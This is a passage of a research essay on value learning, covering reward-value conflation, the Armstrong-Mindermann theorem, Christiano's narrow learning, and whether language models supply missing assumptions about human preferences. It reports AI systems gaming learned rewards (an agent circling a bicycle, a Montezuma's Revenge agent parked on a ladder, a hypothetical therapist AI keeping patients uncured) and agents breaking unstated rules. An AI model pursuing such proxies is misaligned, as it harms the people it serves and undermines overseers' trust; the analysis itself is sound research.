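where κ, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At 0.1, the learned function is nine parts reward and one part value.

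Their example environment has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step, and then reaches the instrumental goal.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is M, which is large. The agent then drops back to the common state.

When ε is 1/15 and M is 20, the best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Going to the instrumental goal and staying there earns −1 per step forever. Marklund and colleagues call this outcome severe misalignment because no policy does worse.

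If we set the value of the common state to zero, the formulas give the instrumental goal a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal is an unpleasant place that is nearly as valuable as the terminal goal, because the terminal goal is one step away. So even a small share of V makes it look attractive:

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step, if it keeps moving | Learned reward per step, if it stays at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the policy it picks |
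|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 15% | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1 |
| 100% | 16.8 | 2.10 | 16.8 | −1 |

The conflation does no harm until it reaches about 12.6%, when the agent switches from the best policy to the worst. This threshold falls as the terminal goal becomes rarer and more valuable. If the average wait is 1,000 steps and M is 1,000, a conflation of 0.2% is enough to cause the switch.

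The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation κ, however small, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove that ε below κ/3 and M above 9/κ² are sufficient. For a conflation of 10%, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These limits are conservative, since the table shows the same failure at a much smaller M.

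Here the agent collects the bonus again on every step it stays in the state, whereas with potential shaping it gives the bonus back when it leaves.

### Why ordinary reward learning does this

A system could conflate means and ends because a programmer rewarded progress towards a goal. Marklund and colleagues mention an agent that earned points for steering a bicycle towards a goal and learned to ride in circles indefinitely. A system can also conflate them when it learns from people's choices. People who compare two clips of behaviour consider what happens next, and Knox and colleagues pointed out that the usual model of their choices leaves this out.

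The paper's second theorem concerns comparisons between single steps from the same starting state. If people take the future into account, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data, then the learned reward function equals V plus a constant, which is 100% conflation of reward with value. The third theorem shows that in the three-state example this leads to the worst policy whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.08 when ε is 1/15. The terminal goal has to be worth more than 1 to justify the trip, so the failure covers nearly every case in which the trip is worth making. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward and produce a mixture of reward and value, but even a mixture can be enough to cause the failure.

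Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system trained on therapists' choices between transcripts could learn to reward the one-minute successes. Because a cured patient stops coming, the system might keep producing one-minute successes indefinitely. The provider could fix that once it noticed, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

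The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect trouble when the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding but valuable states are easy to revisit. Booking one appointment doesn't meet the second condition, because the task ends once the assistant has booked it.

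With the same numbers, the true reward depends on how long the agent runs. If an agent with 15% conflation starts at the instrumental goal and is switched off after a fixed number of steps, it gets the most learned reward by waiting there and moving to the terminal goal on the last step. Its true total is 19 over two steps, which is the most possible, 11 over ten steps, and −79 over a hundred. Going straight to the terminal goal and then doing nothing would have earned 19 each time.

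This is a serious problem for narrow learning in Christiano's sense, because a system that learns someone's subgoals and then maximises them is designed to treat means as ends.

### Separating means from ends

The regret model of Knox and colleagues accounts for people looking ahead, but it works only if they understand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure to its right. Someone who believes that the left edge connects to the right edge will prefer to see the robot go left. If the edges don't connect, a system that assumes the person knows this will conclude that there is something good on the left.

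Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by the reward inside it plus the person's estimate of what will follow, whether or not that estimate is right. The system infers both the reward and the estimate from the person's choices between clips. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancel out.

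The method needs normative assumptions. It assumes that a reward function can represent what a person wants in the long run, and that the person chooses between two clips as they would between the whole futures they imagine following each one. It also assumes that they choose in line with their preferences more often than not. These assumptions are weaker than requiring people to have true beliefs, but they are about long-run preferences, which a narrow learner was supposed to be able to ignore. The simulated people followed the model exactly, which real people won't.

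### Plans that look like tastes

Long plans can lead a system to mistake a means for an end, even before it maximises anything. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the real goal could be right every time, but if small errors in its model of the plan make 2% of its predictions wrong, it will be less accurate than the first system. If the plan lasted only ten days, the wrong explanation would be right just 90% of the time. So the longer the plan, the less accuracy a system gains by inferring the goal behind it. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first system will still predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

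The available data make this worse because online services mostly have brief records of many people, and it is hard to infer a plan from a brief record. Even a service that follows the same people for years has data on only part of their lives. It may record a student reading Wikipedia most evenings but not the exam or internship the reading was for.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a standard model, which allows only for random errors, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. When she did finish, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, because the model attributed the whole sequence to random error. A model that allowed for putting too much weight on the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Wrong assumptions about a person's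 beliefs can cause similar mistakes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano wrote that it wasn't clear whether anything short of the ambitious approach could solve the problem people ultimately care about, since a clever enough machine will make long-term plans that no human would think of. But he argued that the narrow approach can do more than it seems to.

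His first argument is that some instrumental goals are robust. Whatever their final goals, most people want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, to gain resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A system could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave people to decide later what to do with the results. It would have to learn a sound concept of "meaningful control" but not resolve questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

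This is a good answer to the problem of dollars. A system that aims at flexible influence has a reason to sell a collapsing currency. But a preference for keeping control isn't immediate in the way that a preference for a meeting slot is. In the comments on Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Dai objected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" very narrowly when arguing for safety and much more broadly when arguing that such systems could compete. Christiano replied that he meant preferences on reflection. A user may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so her preference for being in control has to mean more than what she would say on the spot. He added that narrow value learning itself was intended as one step in training a larger system, and wasn't intended to exceed its overseer's abilities.

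That reply clears up the ambiguity, but someone then has to decide which kind of reflection counts, which brings back a hard normative question. Christiano acknowledged that there is no settled definition and that perhaps no process of reflection would capture what people actually prefer. Ratings are unlikely to supply the answer, since users gave high ratings to the risky conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

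Some researchers have tried to define control without inferring what people want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions affect what happens later. Suppose a person presses each of two buttons half the time. The choice carries one bit of information about the future if the buttons open different doors, and none if they open the same door. This partly answers Dai, since a system in a simple environment can keep a person's options open without knowing what they are for.

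The guarantee that empowerment helps people get what they want still depends on assumptions about ends and planners. The person must be Boltzmann-rational, every state must be reachable, and the possible reward functions must be spread evenly over the states. The measure also reflects what people currently do. A fire exit that someone uses once in a thousand trips adds only about 0.01 bits of empowerment, so an assistant would lose almost nothing by blocking it. Later papers make similar assumptions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses empowerment as a stand-in for the user's reward function, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which extends the idea to many people, relies on a given model of how people behave.

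Christiano's second argument is that a system can keep asking questions as circumstances change. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, makes the same point about King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie that was uncertain about the wish could have asked whether he meant food as well. But a genie that is sure Midas wants gold for its own sake has no reason to ask. If it gives even a modest probability to his wanting gold for what it buys, it has a reason to ask when he reaches for his dinner, because the two explanations differ on whether he wants the food turned to gold. So asking reduces how much a system has to know about ends, but the system needs a rough idea of them to know when to ask.

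Third, a system might help people deliberate. It would correct slips that run against what they are trying to do at that moment, such as misreading a source or losing track of an argument. People's considered conclusions would then guide what the system does next. It can spot these slips without knowing where the deliberation should end up. One commenter objected that deliberation may be safe only because people can't act on all their wishes about it. Someone might want to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further, and realise only later that this would have been a mistake. A system that granted the wish would have prevented them from realising this. To refuse the wish, the system would need a view about what good deliberation is.

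### Length and novelty

A long task and an unfamiliar one depend on people's ends for different reasons:

| | Familiar circumstances | New circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Book Tuesday's meeting. Her past choices are enough. | Get her to the hospital during a rail strike. The assistant needs to know what the hour is for. |
| Long task | Book her weekly team meeting for a year. The assistant needs to know what would make the meeting pointless. | Look after her savings for ten years. The assistant needs to know what she wants the money for, and how that might change. |

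For long tasks in familiar circumstances, the length that matters is the time between corrections. Suppose the user's priorities drift so that the assistant's mistakes cause her no loss in the first month after a correction, a loss of 1 in the second month, 2 in the third, and so on. If the assistant asks her every three months, she loses (0 + 1 + 2) × 4 = 12 over a year. If it asks once a year, she loses 66. Regular questions deal well with this gradual change, which is the kind Shah had in mind, but not with a currency that collapses overnight.

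Novelty is harder to manage, because the user's past choices don't show how a new option, such as a new 11:00 slot in the calendar, relates to old ones. To manage ten years of savings, the assistant has to know how she would weigh an early retirement against a child's education, possibly before she has a child.

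## Do language models already contain the missing assumptions?

Managing someone's savings for ten years requires a rough idea of what people want money for. Developers don't program that idea into chatbots, yet most chatbots can explain why a parent might put a child's education ahead of early retirement. If language models learn such ideas from human writing, developers may not have to write down the normative assumptions themselves.

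In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes is simple given a human theory of mind, our ability to work out what other people believe and want, but complex without one. We can't switch ours off, so the split always looks easy to us, even though it is very hard to write as code.

### A few labels and a library

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a system might acquire this ability. Programmers would label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and tell the system that people are at least weakly rational. These labels contain little information, but they are meant to give the system a basic idea of what a preference is, so that it can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels as evidence about what people want.

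He also says this could fail because biases may have too little in common for a system to identify them from a few examples. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The system would then classify cases correctly when they resemble the labelled examples but make large errors on cases that differ more. Giving the system more text might not help, because understanding what people write already requires a theory of mind. For example, one website credits Herodotus with the remark that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A human reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine and whether Herodotus was exaggerating. If a system can't assess these things, it can learn only that somebody wrote those words.

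Language models offer a way to test this. They learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, which includes people's comments on behaviour as well as descriptions of it. If a man in a story boards the wrong train, the next sentence is more likely to mention his annoyance than his delight. A model that predicts such sentences well needs something that serves the same function as the writer's theory of mind.

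Theorem 1 still applies, so even perfect prediction of every sentence wouldn't determine what anyone wants. Developers get an answer by asking the model what a person wants and believing the reply. Trusting the reply is a normative assumption, but it can be stated in one line because the people who wrote the training text have supplied the details.

### Do models interpret people as people do?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this in two ways. First, they asked models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 problems such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Then they gave the models 47 observations of someone choosing one set of objects over others, and asked what that person liked. The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o when it reasoned step by step:

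| Task | Correlation with a rational-choice model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which gamble people take | 0.94 | 0.61 (what people really chose) |
| Inferring what someone likes from a choice | 0.95 | 0.97 (what other people inferred) |

In the first task, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48, so GPT-4o's predictions greatly overestimated how rational people are. The predictions came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked the model to predict what monkeys would do.

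In the second task, GPT-4o drew almost the same conclusions as people, because people also interpret each other as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are because they learn from edited writing, from which authors have removed many of their mistakes.

Both results support Armstrong's remark. The learner in Theorem 1 could already predict behaviour but not interpret it, and GPT-4o was much better at interpreting people's behaviour as we do than at predicting it. But GPT-4o also reproduced our errors, such as assuming that people have good judgement. If someone buys lottery tickets because they overestimate their chances, an interpreter who makes this assumption will conclude that they enjoy gambling.

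In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found a cruder kind of reasoning in two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. They invented two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that people like Tenits better, since 12 is more than 11, but the models still favoured Tenits in their own choices.

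They also gave the models research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more of it the models showed, even when the paper described it as a bias. This resembles Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, in which a system treats psychology papers as more examples of behaviour and misses their claims about which behaviour is a mistake. However, they told the models to answer using only the information provided, which the models could have taken as an instruction to copy it. Both experiments asked the models for their own choices, and a model might copy a bias in those choices but still recognise it as a bias in someone else's.

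### Using a model to spot mistakes

Horter and colleagues tested recognition more directly by having a language model judge how likely each recorded preference is to reflect a cognitive bias. They then set the rationality parameter separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, θ is the level at which the system starts to discount a preference heavily, and k sets how sharply it does so. A preference that looks biased gets a β near 0, so it has almost no effect on the reward model.

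Suppose three annotators fall for a trick question and one doesn't. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by three to one. If the judge's estimates lead to a β of 0.1 for each of the three and 0.9 for the fourth, the right answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. The method can't reverse a biased preference, because β never falls below zero, so the right answer can win only if at least one annotator preferred it.

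In the larger of two experiments, Horter and colleagues built a training set in which three out of four preferences favoured the biased answer. Before training on it, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

The judge in that experiment was a small model, Mistral-7B, and it had the direction backwards for some kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find these kinds and flip the judge's verdicts on them. That took 580 labels for 29 kinds, compared with tens of thousands of test cases in the data. This is close to Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few labels make a large store of knowledge usable. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.2, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time without this correction, in a smaller set covering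 eight biases.

Recognising the bias was essential. The correct-answer rate rose by over 80 points where the small judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point where it was less than 55% accurate. The test was also easy, because Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators and most of the eight biases are errors of probability, such as the gambler's fallacy, that textbooks explain and hardly anyone disputes. It is harder to decide whether a liking for long answers is a mistake, because no textbook settles the question.

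### What users leave unsaid

A person who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose the only copy of something important. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests of this kind. Each scenario contained clues to an unstated requirement, such as a backup service the agent could check before deleting anything. Two experts had to agree that the requirement reflected what users in general would expect. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios.

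That figure understates how well models handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised the scenarios until a model failed, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Since each remaining scenario was passed by at least one leading model, the failures are better evidence that models apply shared expectations unreliably than that they lack them.

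Some missing information isn't common knowledge, so a model couldn't learn it from general text. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context or the rules about what the agent may do. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of software for managing an agent's tools, in 20,160 runs. Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced it by only 2.1 points, but they reduced the share of runs that obeyed the rules by 73.0 points.

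Huang and colleagues counted a violation even if the request never mentioned the rule. A careful human contractor might have broken some of these rules too, so the 73 points don't measure a lack of common sense. I'm more worried by their estimate that clarifying questions would prevent few of the violations. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result under full instructions. The estimate is low because agents rarely asked questions in the runs where they broke a rule. An agent can tell that something is missing when it has no goal, but a task may seem complete to an agent that doesn't know a rule exists.

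General knowledge can still help an agent decide when to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a standard approach in which a question is worth asking if the answer improves later decisions enough to outweigh the burden of asking. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old settings file, and losing it would be 100 times as bad for the user, if she needs it, as being asked a question. If there is a 5% chance that she needs it, the expected loss is five times the burden of a question, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is only half that burden, so it should go ahead. The agent can't tell from the file alone how likely she is to need it, but human writing includes many accounts of people who deleted something they needed, and these can help it estimate the chance.

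Training can improve this judgement. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask useful questions asked them for 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarifying about 84% of the time. *iPrefBench* (2026) adds the user's history, and distinguishes between details the agent could work out from that history and details only the user knows. Giving agents a separate stage for questions raised their success rate, but they also asked more unnecessary questions.

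### The dispute over GPT-4

Soon after GPT-4 appeared, people began to debate what this kind of knowledge implies. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they had expected.

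In one of the institute's best-known examples, by co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wish didn't mention her safety or anything else the person cared about. Barnett took such examples to mean that specifying human values would be hard. However, GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Developers could therefore ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function, which would be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

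Barnett's claim was about having a function that people could inspect and use. An AI that understood human values but lied or stayed silent wouldn't provide one. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about these values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting a system to prefer what people value, and that the ability to predict those values didn't achieve this. Another participant pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment.

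Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied that the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, and that human-level answers to moral dilemmas do not provide such concepts. When Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find them, Soares said they couldn't, at least not directly. He thought pointing a system at what careful people would conclude after reflection might work, but that pointing it at a language model's representation of those people would probably be much worse, because small errors in how the model represents their reasoning could grow into large differences in what the system aims for.

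Another commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what we get by asking people, while the MIRI researchers used it to mean what people would endorse after long, idealised reflection. The first is roughly what a narrow learner needs, and the second is close to the target of ambitious value learning.

Later evidence supports Barnett on the first meaning. GPT-4o's inferences closely matched people's, and Horter and colleagues used a language model's judgement inside reward learning, much as Barnett had proposed. But systems that have this knowledge don't always act on it, as the agents that broke written limits showed. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was about as likely as chance to pick a harmful answer, which also gives some support to Soares's worry. Picking the best of a few dozen answers is much milder optimisation than Soares had in mind.

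### Two people with the same diary

General knowledge about people, even combined with a complete record of one person's life, isn't always enough to infer what that person wants. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, consider an assistant that reads the diary of someone who enjoys the company of a religious community and is considering whether to join. Suppose every diary entry and message would be the same in two possible worlds, but the diarist would be better off joining in only one of them. According to their Proposition 6.4, any method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

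The method receives the same record in both worlds, so it recommends joining with the same probability x, and declining with the same probability y, in each. It is therefore right with probability x in the first world and y in the second. Since x and y can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is no more than one half. Another thousand pages from the same diary wouldn't change this, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

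Alpay and Alpay describe the result as a restricted version of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann studied. The result requires only a preference that the diarist hasn't yet expressed, not strange planners. Advising the diarist to wait doesn't avoid the problem, since waiting is another choice that may be wrong.

They allow three exceptions. The diarist could state a preference directly and reliably. Someone could intervene, for example by changing the diarist's circumstances and seeing what happens. Or there could be a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

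A language model's general knowledge can provide only the last of these, and usually in a weaker form, by making one world less likely. Suppose nine out of ten people who write diaries like this one would be better off not joining. A system that relies on this will be right for 90% of them. Like the calendar assistant, it can't do better by collecting more of the same record, so it has to ask the diarist.

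A system can also treat its own guesses as evidence. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small language model 32 invented cases, each with a clear statement or event record, and asked two versions of a yes-or-no question about each. The model answered 45 of the 64 questions correctly. They then added five copies of a machine-written summary that contradicted the original record, and labelled them as summaries. The score fell to 32, the score expected from guessing. Larger models may do better, but an assistant that stores its own interpretations of a user and rereads them later could face the same problem.

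### Whose mistakes?

A model that learns from text also learns some people's opinions about which choices are mistakes. Textbooks say that someone who drives through a snowstorm to a concert just because the ticket was expensive is committing the sunk cost fallacy, but the driver may see it as avoiding waste. Sunk cost is one of the eight biases that GPT-5.2 learned to recognise well, and a system that used its judgments would discount the driver's choice. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend their method by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

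Even experts disagree about some of these findings. One review of 150 studies estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96 times as heavily as an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih reanalyzed the same data and put the figure at only 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of the same size. On the first estimate, losing $10 feels about as bad as winning $19.60 feels good. On the second, the equivalent win is $10.70, so there is hardly any bias to correct. A language model trained on both papers still needs some basis for choosing between them.

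### Narrow learning with a broad prior

The text a language model is trained on shows that people want to keep their backups, but also that they don't want to die, that they love their children and that they argue about God. The model's knowledge therefore extends beyond short tasks and immediate wants. An assistant built on it already has the rough idea of people's ends that Dai thought a narrow learner would need. It can work out that a user who wanted dollars last week won't want them after the currency collapses, even if nobody has told it why she wanted them.

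This makes narrow learning more practical but less narrow, because the assistant uses assumptions about what people ultimately care about to interpret what they want on a given day. If those assumptions are good enough for that, an ambitious learner can start from them too.

Language models are more reliable for narrow value learning than for ambitious value learning, however. Millions of people have written about missed meetings and lost files, and they mostly agree. If the assistant gets one of these cases wrong, the user can usually correct it. Far fewer people have written about whether to copy human minds into computers or how to divide the resources of other planets, and they disagree. A language model can report this disagreement accurately without settling which side a system should act on.

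## Does the distinction explain why the theorems changed practice so little?

Reward modelling was developed years before language models contained enough information about people to supply the missing assumptions, so its developers had to choose some of their own. They chose very simple ones and hardly changed them after Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem appeared. One explanation is that they could ignore the theorem because they only wanted to learn narrow preferences. Their papers lend this some support, but the reason they give in them is that a machine can simply ask people what they want.

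### The theorem in the main papers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's comparisons of video clips. The contractors who compared the clips had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and a comparison typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

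The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula with one adjustment, a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) + 0.05

If clip A has 5 more reward than clip B, the plain formula predicts that people will pick it 99.3% of the time, and the adjusted one predicts 94.4%. The adjustment allows for slips but not for consistent errors, such as favoring clips that look impressive. Christiano and colleagues also knew that comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward function, so they shifted the predicted rewards to average zero.

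"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out in June 2017, six months before the theorem, and so couldn't have cited it. But Paul Christiano, its first author, had described the easy goal inference problem in 2015. He already knew that a system can't outperform people without a model of their mistakes.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) did cite the theorem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out the research programme that gave reward modelling its name. One of them, Tom Everitt, had proved the regret bound that Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed. The theorem appears in the paper's section on alternatives to reward modelling, which describes inverse reinforcement learning as impossible "in full generality". The section's next objection is that inverse reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to communicate. Saying that you want coffee at eight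 every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

Leike and colleagues list five challenges that they expect reward modelling to face, and the theorem is not among them. The five concern the amount of feedback, unfamiliar situations, agents that exploit loopholes in the reward model, unacceptable outcomes, and agents that fail to pursue the reward they are given. Leike and colleagues rely on the assumption that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, because most people manage to learn one another's, rather than on a theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann started from the same fact about people but concluded that they must share normative assumptions, whereas Leike and colleagues concluded that a neural network could learn to recognise intentions from labelled examples, as it learns to tell cats from dogs.

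They also write that with unlimited data from the right situations, a lookup table would be enough to learn the correct reward function. This seems to contradict the theorem, whose learner can't find the reward function even with a complete record of behaviour. The two are compatible only if people's feedback correctly reports what they want. If annotators never check a drug dose, a lookup table of their ratings would include their errors.

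OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, applied the same approach to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its aim as making models act as the user intends, citing Leike and colleagues. Later critics of RLHF have mostly focused on other problems. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations by Stephen Casper and colleagues covers reward hacking, poor generalisation, and the difficulty of representing many people's values with a single reward.

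Anthropic's practice comes closer to what Armstrong and Mindermann recommended. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reports that Anthropic first asked annotators to judge answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they were. Its later method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. A developer who writes "prefer the less toxic answer" explicitly states a normative assumption. But developers could have arrived at written principles without knowing of the theorem, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the theorem influenced them.

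### Where the theorem had an effect

The theorem has had more influence on research and teaching than on products. One of the paper's three reviewers at NeurIPS 2018, a machine learning conference, praised it for giving a theoretical reason to study human irrationality more closely. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues took up that problem in their gridworld experiment, and Skalse and Abate later worked out which errors in a model of people are harmless. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford course text, teaches that behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal underlying preferences, and explains what this means for economists who infer preferences from behaviour.

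Citation counts probably understate this influence, because a researcher can learn about the problem from later work without reading the original theorem. Xing, who proved a closely related result about annotators with limited attention, cites the gridworld experiment but not Armstrong and Mindermann.

### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could account for the small effect on practice, and they lead us to expect different things:

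| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Developers pursue narrow targets | Those who aim at broad, difficult tasks take the theorem more seriously |
| They already assumed that people are noisily rational | Specialists treat the theorem as old news |
| They ask people directly | They accept the theorem for behaviour that a machine watches, and think that asking avoids the problem |
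| The theorem names a gap but offers no method | Developers adopt a method for closing the gap once someone provides one |
| They find failures by testing and patch them | Methods change after a bad result, not after a proof |
| Companies favour what ships | Researchers with nothing to sell use more careful models of people |
| They haven't heard of the theorem | Developers who know it work differently from those who don't |

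The simplest evidence, that the Bradley-Terry formula survived the theorem, doesn't help us choose, because every row of the table predicts it.

### Did developers aim at narrow targets?

Christiano had the impression that most practitioners didn't see ambitious value learning even as a long-term research goal, but as a different kind of project with no direct relevance to the problems they wanted to solve. The early experiments fit this impression. A contractor comparing two one-second clips of a robot needs no view about the future of civilisation to judge which clip is closer to a backflip, and is very unlikely to get this wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that existing methods can work well on many well-specified problems, but say that systematic human errors limit these methods on tasks that people don't find trivial.

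However, Christiano was describing practitioners' interests before the theorem existed. His remark shows that they would have had little use for a theorem about ambitious learning, but it can't show that they read this one and dismissed it for that reason.

The research programme of Leike and colleagues is a better test, because they knew the theorem and their aims were broad. They wanted methods that would still work for agents with superhuman ability in many domains, and their examples ranged from ordering food to running a business. They recognised that breadth makes the problem harder. A more complex task requires the agent to know more about what the user wants, and an agent that cleans a room can do more damage than one that picks music. If narrow aims were the main reason for ignoring the theorem, we would expect this programme to include a theory of human error.

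Leike and colleagues instead proposed helping people give better feedback. In their method, recursive reward modelling, developers first train assistants on simpler tasks, and the assistants then help people judge harder ones. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel can't read every draft, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would build up from one stage to the next.

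A defender of the narrowness explanation could reply that this programme is broad but shallow. It targets a user's intentions for a task, and Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside whose preferences an agent should serve and how to weigh different people's preferences. They also want only a "minimal viable product", and compare themselves to physicists, who can send people to the moon without a unified theory of the four forces. That attitude probably made the theorem seem less urgent. But when they explain what is wrong with inverse reinforcement learning, they point out that people can state what they want. They don't say that the theorem stops mattering when the preferences are shallow.

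### Asking instead of watching

The theorem still applies when a developer asks people what they want, because what people say is also behaviour, but asking changes which assumption the developer has to defend. Inferring from someone's morning routine that they like coffee requires a theory of how habit, tiredness and the available alternatives affect what people drink, whereas believing a request for coffee requires only the assumption that people who ask for coffee usually want it.

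Rohin Shah's change of mind shows how attractive this can be even to someone who knows the theorem well. He told Filan in 2020 that he had begun the gridworld experiment because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise a utility function, so the crucial task was to give it the right one. By the interview he no longer believed this, and he wouldn't bet on the paper mattering for the alignment of very advanced AI.

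Shah instead described an assistant that someone asks to design a city. It would read what planners have written, survey the future residents, and bring its plans back to the client for approval. Filan suggested that such a system might learn a fifth of what it needed to know by inferring goals from watching people, and Shah said he had imagined much less. Shah still thought that systems would have to account for human biases at some point. But designing a city is the kind of task for which Christiano doubted that simple models of error would work, so narrow aims can't explain why Shah lost interest in modelling biases.

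### Old news without a remedy

The NeurIPS reviews are the best record of how machine learning researchers first reacted to the theorem. One reviewer doubted that the paper would have much impact, because it offered few solutions. The reviewer wrote that ambiguity in reward functions was already well known, and that the usual methods come close enough in performance even though they aren't guaranteed to find the true reward. The reviewer also pointed out that researchers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to mimic someone who is good at a task.

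The reviewer was right about imitation, where the ambiguity does no harm, so this narrow aim explains some of the indifference. It doesn't explain the indifference in reward modelling, whose developers want systems that do better than people. Leike and colleagues rejected imitation as a long-term strategy for this reason.

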